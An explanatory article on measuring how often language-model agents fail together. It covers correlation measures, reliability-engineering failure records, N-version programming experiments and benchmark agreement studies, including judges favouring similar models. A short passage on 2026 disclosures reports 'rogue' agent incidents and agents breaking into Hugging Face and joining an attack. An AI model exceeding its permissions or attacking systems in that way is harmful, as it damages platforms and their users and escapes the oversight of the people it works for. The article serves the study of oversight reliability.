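# Measuring Error Correlation Between Language-Model Agents

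## What it means for agents' errors to be correlated

Language-model agents increasingly check one another's work. An agent here is a language model together with its instructions, tools and memory, carrying out a task in one or more steps. One agent may draft and another review, several may answer the same question while a program takes the most common answer, or a second agent may serve as a backup in case the first fails. These arrangements help only to the extent that the agents fail on different tasks. If the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, their errors are correlated, and adding a second agent helps less than its own error rate would lead you to expect.

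Suppose two agents review the same 1,000 documents. Every document contains one fault, and each agent misses the fault in 100 of them, so each has an error rate of 10%. How many faults get past both? The error rates alone do not settle it. The answer could be none, if the two agents miss different documents, or it could be all 100. Here is one possibility in between:

| | Agent 2 misses the fault | Agent 2 finds it | Total |
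|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 misses the fault** | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| **Agent 1 finds it** | 54 | 846 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The top-left cell is the one that matters most. It counts the joint failures, the documents on which both agents fail.

### From error rates to joint failures

To turn the table into a single number, give each agent an error indicator: a variable that is 1 on a document where the agent fails and 0 where it succeeds. Call the indicators E₁ and E₂. Their averages are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both agents fail, so its average is the joint-failure rate. The covariance of the two indicators is therefore P(both fail) − p₁p₂, which is the joint failures that occurred minus those that independent agents would produce. A variable that is 1 with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Divide the covariance by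 the two standard deviations and the result is the Pearson correlation, written φ when both variables take only the values 0 and 1:

φ = (P(both fail) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Rearranging gives the formula on which most of this subject rests:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the joint failure rate expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. With both error rates at 10%, independent agents (φ = 0) fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of documents, or 10 in 1,000. With φ = 0.4, the rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%, or 46 in 1,000, which matches the table above. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compute the same φ directly from the four cells. They multiply the two diagonal cells, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and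 column totals. For the document reviewers, this gives (846 × 46 − 54 × 54) / 90,000 = 0.4.

A correlation of 0.4 has a large effect here. Among the 100 documents where the first agent missed the fault, the second agent catches 54, while an independent agent would catch 90.

The two error rates also limit how often the agents can fail together, whatever the correlation. The joint failure rate is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two agents cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. It is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that number is positive, so two agents that each fail on 60% of items must both fail on at least 20%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of one model with a 10% error rate and another with 5%. The pair fails together on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent and on 5% at worst,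 a tenfold difference with no change in either model's accuracy.

These limits also apply to φ, so φ is easy to misread. If two agents have error rates of 10% and 5%, φ cannot exceed about 0.69, even if the weaker agent fails whenever the better one does. If both rates are 10%, φ cannot fall below about −0.11, which it reaches when the agents never fail together. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report φ as a fraction of the highest value that the error rates allow.

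Because the formula has two terms, a low correlation does not guarantee few joint failures. If two agents each miss 30% of faults and their φ is only 0.1, both miss 111 faults in 1,000. If two agents each miss 5% and their φ is 0.6, both miss 31, so the less correlated pair is much worse.

Real models whose errors are less correlated can still make more errors together. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, and measured false agreement, which is how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. On Geometry of Truth, a set of short factual statements, the least correlated pair accepted 4.9% of the false claims together, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs consisted of weaker judges, whose higher error rates raised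 false agreement more than their lower correlation reduced it.

The same study shows that the two terms can change separately. The researchers read each model's verdict both from its output and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. After they matched how often the two methods answered "true", switching from outputs to probes cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes were more accurate but no more independent, with an average φ of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for outputs.

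### Four meanings of shared error

People use "correlated errors" loosely, and at least four different things go by that name.

The loosest meaning is that two agents give the same answer. Agreement is easy to count because it needs no answer key (the reference answers used to grade outputs), but most of the shared answers may be correct. If the document reviewers report only "fault" or "no fault", they agree on 892 of the 1,000 documents and are both right on 846 of those 892. Accuracy alone raises agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of items by chance, because both are so often right.

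Joint failure is narrower and means that both agents are wrong on the same item, whether or not their wrong answers match. φ tracks this. Kuncheva and Whitaker list the joint-failure rate as the "double-fault" measure and separate it from the share of items on which exactly one agent is right. For the document reviewers, those figures are 4.6% and 10.8%.

Two agents can also give the same wrong answer. If one reviewer passes a faulty contract as clean and the other flags a harmless clause in it, both are wrong, but in different ways. φ doesn't capture this difference because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Goel and colleagues note that error consistency, a related measure that adjusts for accuracy, has the same limitation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures matching mistakes by taking the questions that both models of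 a pair got wrong and counting how often their wrong answers were the same. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard hosted by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% at random.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines joint failure and matching mistakes into one measure by multiplying two factors. The first factor is the share of items that both models get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong. The second is the share of those joint failures on which the two wrong answers match. For the document reviewers, the first factor is 46 out of 154, or about 30%, compared with about 5% if the reviewers were independent.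 If the second factor were 60%, as on Helm, about 28 of the 46 joint failures would be identical mistakes. Anyone who compared the two answers would see a disagreement on the other 18.

Being wrong for the same reason is another distinct case, and the best illustrations come from software written by people. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from a single specification, then ran them all on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 that the published failure rates imply if the versions failed independently.

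Some of the faults behind these numbers appeared in several versions but rarely made them fail together. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the code and also found apparently different logical errors that made versions fail on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult for several parts of the solution.

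One fault from the experiment also shows that pairs with the same φ can differ in how much their errors overlap. Two versions overlooked the same way that three points can lie on a straight line. One failed 231 times because of it and the other 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Counting only those failures, φ for the pair is about 0.40, the same as for the document reviewers. But 0.40 is the highest value possible for these two programs, given how often each failed. The first program would have caught none of the second one's errors from this fault, while the second document reviewer catches more than half of the first one's.

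### Which kind matters for a vote, a reviewer and a backup

A vote fails when too many agents give the same wrong answer. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, consider eleven programs choosing among three possible outputs, with five votes for the right output and three for each wrong one. Six of the programs, more than half, have failed, but choosing the most common output still gives the right result. With only two possible outputs, the six failed programs would all give the same wrong output and outvote the other five. So in a yes-or-no vote, agents that err together always give the same wrong answer. Open-ended questions protect a vote better because wrong answers can differ. That protection shrinks if one wrong answer is much more tempting than the rest, since errors then concentrate on it as they would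 if few answers were possible.

A second reviewer can work in two ways. It can accept or reject what the first agent produced, in which case the harm comes when it accepts an error. Or it can do the task again, and something compares the two results. Two different wrong answers are then nearly as useful as one right and one wrong, because either combination raises an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe two systems of this second type. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a large enough difference between their outputs disconnected the system and left the crew with backup procedures. On part of the Swedish railways, a difference turned the signals red. Such a comparison misses only matching errors. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, where the verdicts were yes or no, disagreement between two probes exposed on average only 39% to 43% of the more accurate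 probe's errors, depending on the type of probe.

A backup takes over after the first agent has failed. If the backup also fails, the task remains undone whether or not the two wrong answers match, so only joint failure matters. The relevant measure is the chance that the backup fails given that the first agent did. In the document example, this chance is 46%, compared with the backup's overall error rate of 10%.

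The reason for a failure does not affect any of these outcomes. Knight and Leveson make the same point about programs: once they are running, it only matters whether they fail together. The cause does matter a great deal for fixing the problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated their experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Across 48 programs there were 429 coincident failures, against about 115 expected under independence, although majority voting still reduced failures considerably. The researchers repeatedly traced the faults to a small set of weaknesses in the specification. Rewriting the weak passages should help every program at once, whereas adding another agent that reads the same specification may not. Knight and Leveson judged that the common faults in their experiment did not come from the specification, so a clearer one would probably have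 helped little.

### A correlation needs a named set of items

The error correlation φ between two agents depends on the items (questions or tasks) used to test them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the errors of 15 frontier models and found a mean pairwise correlation of 0.464 on a mix of benchmarks that such models have largely mastered, and 0.382 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The correlation varied more for the probes of Gorbett and colleagues, from 0.19 on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, to 0.43 on IMDB film reviews, with largely the same models.

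Adding easy documents to a test set can raise φ even when the agents make exactly the same mistakes. The independent reviewers had 10 joint failures in 1,000 documents and a φ of zero. If we add 9,000 documents that both reviewers get right, each error rate drops to 1%, the joint-failure rate drops to 0.1%, and φ rises to about 0.09.

The description should also include the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson's programs produced 241 results per test, of which only the final launch decision was a true output. The researchers recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong. Scoring only the launch decision could have given different error rates and a different correlation for the same programs.

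All this makes it hard to predict how often two agents will fail together on their actual work. Engineers estimate shared failure partly from records of past failures, but language-model agents have almost no such records. One proposed substitute is to run models on benchmarks and measure how much they agree beyond chance, especially in their errors. Another is to estimate how often a whole panel (a group of agents given the same task) fails at once from the share of items that every member gets wrong. A third, which needs no answer key, is to count how often agents disagree on new tasks and work out what that implies about their errors. All three can miss a fault that reaches the agents from outside, such as a wrong source document. To study such faults, researchers give several agents the same faulty input and observe the results.

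## What failure records give engineers, and what exists for agents

Reliability engineers have long had to estimate how often a backup fails along with the equipment it backs up. Their simplest method is the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into those due to a fault in that component alone and those due to a common cause, a single fault that disables every component in the group. The beta factor is the fraction of the component's failures that are due to a common cause.

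Here is an estimate from invented counts. A plant operator keeps a log of standby pumps that work in pairs. The pairs have had to start 10,000 times, which makes 20,000 demands on individual pumps. The log lists 180 failures due to a fault in one pump alone, and 10 occasions when a shared cause, such as the wrong grease, disabled both pumps. Those 10 occasions count as 20 pump failures, so the total is 200 and a pump fails on q = 200/20,000 = 1% of demands. The beta factor, b, is 20/200 = 10%. The chance that both pumps fail on the same demand is then roughly

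P(both fail) ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)²

The first term, for shared causes, is 0.1%, and the second, for coincidence, is about 0.008%. Independent pumps with the same failure rate would fail together on 0.01% of demands, so a beta factor of 10% makes joint failure about eleven times as likely.

With these numbers the error correlation φ is 0.099, almost the same as the beta factor. The two are nearly equal whenever both components have the same low failure rate and the model holds. However, estimating a beta factor requires someone to decide which joint failures had a shared cause and which happened by chance, while φ counts them all.

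The beta-factor model is cruder for groups of three or more components, because it leaves out shared causes that disable some components but not all. Engineers with enough data often use the alpha-factor model instead, which gives the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The pump log contains 190 events, and both pumps failed in 10 of them, so the alpha factor for two pumps is 5.3%. The beta factor from the same log is 10% because it is a fraction of failed pumps rather than of events.

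### Pooling rare events

A single plant would take a very long time to record ten shared failures. Most countries don't see enough of them for a meaningful analysis either, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025). Several countries therefore began pooling their records in 1994 through the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange, or ICDE. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports what the database now holds. Observations are counted in group-years. One group-year is one year of observing a group of similar components that do the same job in the same plant.

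| Component type | Events | Events in which the whole group failed | Group-years | Group-years per whole-group failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 202 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 838 |
| Heat exchangers | 59 | 4 | 16,997 | 4,249 |
| Digital control systems | 10 | 5 | 59 | 12 |
| All types | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 1,211 |

Across all types, that is about one event per 95 group-years, and even that rate overstates how often components fail together. In another 267 events, at least two components failed but others survived. The remaining 1,757 events, or 80%, are in the database because two or more components were impaired, which can include components that were only degraded or beginning to fail.

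Of the systems in the table, digital control systems are the closest to software agents. They had five whole-group failures in 59 group-years. The apparent rate is high but unreliable, because it is based on so few events over so short a period. Chatri and colleagues write that the members intend to draw qualitative lessons from these events.

Estimating a beta factor from failure events takes a good deal of judgment, beginning with which components to group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follows the NUREG/CR-5485 guidelines, which group components with a high potential to fail together, usually because they share something such as a manufacturer, maintenance regime or environment. NRC staff and the Idaho National Laboratory have discussed revising the grouping guidance because uncertainty in common-cause modeling can lead analysts to overestimate shared failure.

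Analysts must also convert written descriptions into numbers that represent how badly each component was impaired, whether the impairments had the same cause, and whether they were close enough in time to count as one event. ICDE analysts generally take these numbers from the 2007 coding manual for the NRC's common-cause database. These judgments can change the beta factor considerably. Suppose the cause of four of the ten double pump failures is unclear. Counting each of the four as half a shared event lowers the beta factor from 10% to 8%, and counting none of them as shared lowers it to 6%.

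Chatri and colleagues note that reporting rules also vary, so a minor impairment may be reportable in one country and not in another. In trial estimates for diesel generators and pumps, the project had to discard some records as inapplicable and found that some data sets mixed components with different failure rates. The estimates were close to values in German and Nordic handbooks, but this agreement is only partly reassuring because Germany, Sweden and Finland also supply data to ICDE.

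ICDE also records the periods in which nothing went wrong. Members submit how long they observed each group of components, the number of components in it, the test interval and the number of independent failures. They also sign a statement that their data are complete. A country that submits all its data on diesel generators for a given period gets access to everyone else's diesel data for that period, however few plants it runs. Only contributors can see the raw data, which presumably makes operators more candid.

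Where no such record exists, engineers rely entirely on judgment. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, they can derive a beta factor from a checklist about how well the designers separated the redundant parts.

### What a usable record needs

A record that can support an estimate of shared failure needs:

- comparable components;
- a count of demands, or at least of time in service, as well as failures;
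- the same demand put to several components;
- a design that stays the same while the failures accumulate.

Agents in use today do poorly on all of these, though not always for the reason one would expect.

Comparing agents' failures is difficult because an agent is more than its model. Two agents that use the same model can fail in different ways if they have different tools, and two agents with different models may depend on the same source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of two reviewers that look independent because they get their information through separate interfaces, although both interfaces query the same database. A nuclear engineer can find such a connection by inspecting the pipes, but an outsider usually cannot see what an agent is connected to. He and Yu used derivations and simulations, not failure records, to test their method of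 counting shared causes.

Demand counts exist in the logs of the companies that run the agents, but outsiders rarely see them. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out that an established way of building fault trees for engineered systems takes failure probabilities from component data sheets. Language-model agents have no data sheets, so they had to produce their own figures for three agents that read hazard statements from chemical records. They gave each agent nine substances, ten times each. Repeated readings of the same page are not separate demands, so the 267 usable runs amount to somewhere between 9 and 267 independent ones. They had no usage log, so they assumed a mix of easy and hard substances. They also assumed a range of values for the share of failures with a common cause instead of estimating it.

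The pumps in a group face the same emergency and usually the same tests, but agents mostly divide the work, so only one agent sees a given customer's request. Voting panels and second reviewers are exceptions, and their logs would be the closest equivalent to a pump log. But until someone grades the answers in these logs, they show only where the agents disagreed.

Agents lack a stable design because developers replace models within months. ICDE takes one and a half to two years to go from a first draft of its coding guidelines to an exchange of data, and another two to four years to publish a report. By then, developers would have replaced the agents it covered. An agent can also change while keeping its name. Tunctürk and colleagues identified two of their three models by a general name, without a dated version, so anyone who repeats the experiment may be testing a different model.

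Short lifetimes are less of an obstacle than they seem, however, because agents work so fast. Suppose two agents review the same 1,000 documents a day and both miss the fault in 0.1% of them. In ten days they will produce ten joint failures, as many as the pump operator collected in 10,000 starts. But there is no one to find those ten documents. Both agents passed them, so nothing in the system marks them as failures.

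### What the disclosures of 2026 can support

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of agents going wrong. OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's article that month, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, rely heavily on press reports.

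The 19 cases are a minimum count of failures. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of comparable tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be 1.9% for 1,000 tasks and 0.0019% for a million. The dates also don't show whether agents behaved worse in May and June or the company searched those months more thoroughly.

Error correlation is even harder to estimate from failure records. Without the number of tasks on which both agents succeeded, we can't know whether the correlation is positive or negative. For example, a database far better than any that exists might list 40 failures by each of two agents, with 10 tasks on both lists. If the agents had attempted the same 100 tasks, the correlation (φ) would be −0.25, meaning they failed together less often than chance would predict. If they had attempted the same 1,000 tasks, φ would be 0.22.

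Public records also distort the estimate because they tend to omit single failures. When one agent errs and a second catches the mistake, there is usually no harm and no news story. Take the same imaginary agents, with 10 joint failures and 60 single ones, and suppose that every joint failure had a shared cause. The beta factor is 20/80, or 25%. If all the joint failures become public but only 6 of the single ones do, an analyst using the public record would calculate 20/26, or 77%. A company that chooses which cases to publish could also bias the estimate downward. Nuclear operators avoid much of this problem by routinely testing standby equipment, which reveals single failures before anything depends on the component.

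Occasionally an investigation reports how many agents could have failed as well as how many did. After agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. But those agents influenced one another, and the whole attack counts as only one event.

Incident reports are more useful for finding causes than for calculating rates. ICDE members learned from their pooled events that failures of a whole group come mostly from human actions in design or operation and less from faulty manufacturing. They are also studying their ten digital-control events for causes. If AI companies described what the agents in each incident had in common, such as instructions, tools or sources, researchers could recreate those conditions in a test and count how many agents fail.

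### Making a record by testing

In the 1980s, software engineers had much the same problem. Advocates of N-version programming proposed running several independently written programs and accepting the majority's output. Many calculations of the benefit assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson thought no experiment had properly tested this assumption, so they recorded the failures of the 27 student programs described earlier.

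The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. In the main test, the researchers checked every result against a 28th program that had already been run on several million cases. They estimated that the experiment's million cases represented about twenty years of use. The experiment therefore met every requirement on the list: the programs did the same job, the researchers counted every demand, every program received every demand, and nobody changed the code during the test.

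The number of coincident failures described earlier was 100 standard deviations above what would be expected by chance. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of the 1,255 cases, and eight programs failed together on two cases.

Their published counts are detailed enough to calculate φ for individual pairs of programs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California, Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. Chance predicts 0.3 shared failures. The pair's φ is about 0.59, the maximum for those failure rates. Another pair from the two universities failed together on 52 cases, where chance predicts 22, and had a φ below 0.01. An average for all 27 programs would hide this range.

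Some advocates of the method rejected the conclusion. Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and three former students. They argued that the programs were developed casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

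Knight and Leveson replied to their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented their result. They argued that counting identical faults does not settle whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had run its programs on 1,000 inputs and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had never tested for independence. The team's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

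A follow-up experiment of similar size supports Knight and Leveson, and it is better evidence than a reply by one side of the dispute. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The programmers had followed a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the study. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would lower the correlation, but nobody had yet compared processes on the same problem.

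Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for the one problem they studied, and said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They never concluded that voting was useless, and it helped a great deal in their experiment. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the majority would have failed on about 1, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

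Experiments like this remained rare, largely because they took so much work. Each student spent an average of about 48 hours on a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again, now that language models can write programs cheaply. Comparing language models takes even less work, because public leaderboards already hold many models' answers to the same questions.

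## Measuring agreement between models on benchmarks

Leaderboards usually report one score per model, but the answers behind the scores also show how much any two models agree. There are several ways to measure this, and they can give quite different impressions of the same answers. Here are invented answers from two models to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| Question | Answer key | Model 1 | Model 2 | Result |
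|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Both right |
| 2 | C | C | C | Both right |
| 3 | B | B | B | Both right |
| 4 | D | D | D | Both right |
| 5 | A | C | A | Only Model 1 wrong |
| 6 | B | B | D | Only Model 2 wrong |
| 7 | C | C | A | Only Model 2 wrong |
| 8 | D | B | B | Both wrong, same answer |
| 9 | A | C | C | Both wrong, same answer |
| 10 | B | D | A | Both wrong, different answers |

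### Five measures of the same answers

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the models give the same answer. Here the models agree on 6 out of 10 questions, or 60%. Raw agreement counts shared correct answers as well as shared errors, so it tends to rise as models become more accurate.

The error correlation φ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Model 1 has an error rate of 40%, Model 2 has an error rate of 50%, and both fail on 30% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 20%, so φ is (0.3 − 0.2) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.41. φ would be the same if the models had given the same wrong answer to question 10.

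Error consistency comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who used it to compare the mistakes of image-recognition networks with those of people. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, here 70%. The expected overlap, c_exp, is what independent models with the same accuracies would produce: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. Error consistency is the excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

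k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

The name "error consistency" is a little misleading, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, because the measure counts shared successes too. It also treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that missed the same half of a test would score a perfect 1 even if their wrong answers never matched.

Error consistency and φ both divide the covariance of the two error indicators by an average of p₁(1 − p₂) and p₂(1 − p₁). Error consistency uses the arithmetic mean and φ uses the geometric mean. The two measures are therefore equal when the models have the same error rate. Otherwise, error consistency is only slightly closer to zero, so reporting both adds little.

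Agreement when both are wrong depends on which wrong answers the models chose. The two models in the table are both wrong on three questions and give the same answer on two of them, so the rate is 67%. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, the expected rate would be 33%. This measure doesn't reflect how often the models fail together, so a pair with three joint failures in 1,000 questions could also score 67%.

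CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, is the measure that Goel and colleagues developed to count different mistakes as disagreement. It has the same form as error consistency, but the observed term is the share of identical answers, 60% in the table. The expected term is the chance that independent models would both be right, plus the chance that they would both be wrong and pick the same wrong option:

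c_exp = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 36.7%

CAPA = (0.6 − 0.367) / (1 − 0.367) = 0.37

CAPA would be 0.53 if the wrong answers had matched on all three joint failures, and 0.05 if they had matched on none. φ and error consistency would not change in either case.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. The observed term is calculated by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging these sums over all questions. The expected term uses each model's average probability on the right answer instead of its accuracy. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two yes-or-no questions and favor the same answer on each. One model gives its favored answers probabilities of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the other gives them 70% and 60%. Both models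 get the first question right and the second wrong. Error consistency is 1, but CAPA is only 0.21 because both models assign some probability to the other answer.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can be zero even for two identical models. If both give 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three on every question, observed and expected agreement are both 52%, so CAPA is zero. This makes sense if the models draw their answers at random from those probabilities, since their errors would then be independent.

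CAPA combines agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, so it does not show how often both models fail. It also assumes that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Goel and colleagues made this assumption because test writers can shuffle the options, so "B" has no fixed meaning across questions, and a model's overall rate of choosing B would be a poor guide to which wrong answers it is likely to pick.

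On yes-or-no tasks there is only one wrong answer, so that assumption causes no problem. But a single score can hide how agreement differs between two kinds of error. Two agents that screen loan applications might wrongly approve the same applications but wrongly reject different ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends estimating the correlation separately for cases that deserve approval and cases that deserve rejection. An estimate that pools them depends on the proportion of each in the test.

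### Shared mistakes across 350 models

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using data from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. The questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on subjects such as law and astronomy. The rate of agreement was higher than random choice would give for 97.5% of pairs on Helm and every pair on Hugging Face. The high averages mentioned earlier, 60% on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, therefore did not come from a few extreme pairs.

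On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, which republishes the data, lists the same accuracy for both, 77.99%. Overlap this close points more to a common origin or an error in the records than to separate models with similar weaknesses.

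The researchers then used regression to find what such pairs have in common. With accuracy held constant, models from the same company gave matching wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 8. Accuracy was the larger factor on Helm. Based on the regression's coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give matching wrong answers about 14 points more often than two average models on Helm, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces shared mistakes somewhat, but two strong models may still have many in common.

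Their third dataset consisted of 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and 20 models scored how well each pair fit. The researchers scored 450 of the pairs by hand and subtracted these scores from the models' scores to get each model's errors. The errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. However, part of that correlation may come from the human scores, because an unusually low human score makes every model's score look too high on that pair. If the human's errors and the models' errors were all independent and equally large, subtracting the same human score from two models' scores would by itself produce a correlation of 0.5.

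#### Consequences for judging and hiring

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for the others. In the ten-question table, if Model 1 is the judge, Model 2's apparent accuracy equals the two models' raw agreement, 60%, but its real accuracy is 50%. The two shared mistakes add 20 points, and question 5, which Model 2 got right and Model 1 got wrong, takes away 10. If Model 2 is the judge, the shared mistakes again add 20 points, but Model 1 loses 20 on two questions that it got right and Model 2 got wrong, so its apparent accuracy is correct.

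The leaderboard results followed this pattern. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Among the models it overrated, it often overrated those from its own company the most. A judge that reads a full answer might do better, because it may recognize a correct answer that it would not have found itself.

The researchers simulated a hiring market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms using 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm ranked applicants at random. Random ranking is a weak comparison because 20 good recruiters would also turn down many of the same people. The researchers also note that some exclusion may be acceptable if the applicants are a poor fit.

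A second simulation gave each firm one opening and let applicants choose among offers. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found jobs tended to get firms they preferred, because an applicant rated highly by one firm was rated highly by all of them. The firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they shared a model, and best when they used the latest model from each AI company. The latest models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

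### Do judges favor similar models?

Goel and colleagues studied judges that do read full answers. They selected 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that can also be answered without seeing the options, and had 39 models answer them both as multiple choice and in free text. They computed CAPA scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

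Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This correlation alone is weak evidence of bias, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. Partial correlations controlling for accuracy ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. They tended to be higher for the smaller judges.

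In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, Llama scored higher, at 51% compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

Some of this apparent favoritism could reflect real skill. When five models graded the free-text answers against the correct answers, most models did worse than on multiple choice, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well. Adjusting for multiple-choice accuracy would leave some of their skill at free-text answers looking like bias, and five of the nine judges came from those two families. The grading is not fully independent, because three of the five graders also came from those families. Goel and colleagues say they have shown a correlation but not a cause.

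They also tested whether similarity rises with accuracy across 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy, both on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty did not seem to be the main explanation, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

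Kim and colleagues found the same rise with a different measure, which makes it more credible. But both groups calculated their chance rates by assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

### Popular wrong options

On real tests, some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Stanford AIMS Lab shows a constitutional-law question from the HELM data that none of the 71 models got right. The page displays six of the models' answers, and five are B. Those five models may share a misunderstanding, B may be an especially tempting wrong answer, or the answer key may be wrong. We can't tell which from their agreement alone.

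Suppose one wrong option on every question receives 80% of all wrong answers and the other two receive 10% each. Two models that independently choose wrong answers with these probabilities will match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, which is more than the 60% average on Helm. The gap between 60% and the 33% expected from random choice therefore does not prove that the models share anything beyond a tendency to pick the same wrong options.

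Popular wrong options could also partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. A weak model that guesses will spread its errors over all the wrong options, whereas a stronger one may rule out the implausible options and choose the plausible wrong one. Kim and colleagues mention this possibility among the limitations of both studies.

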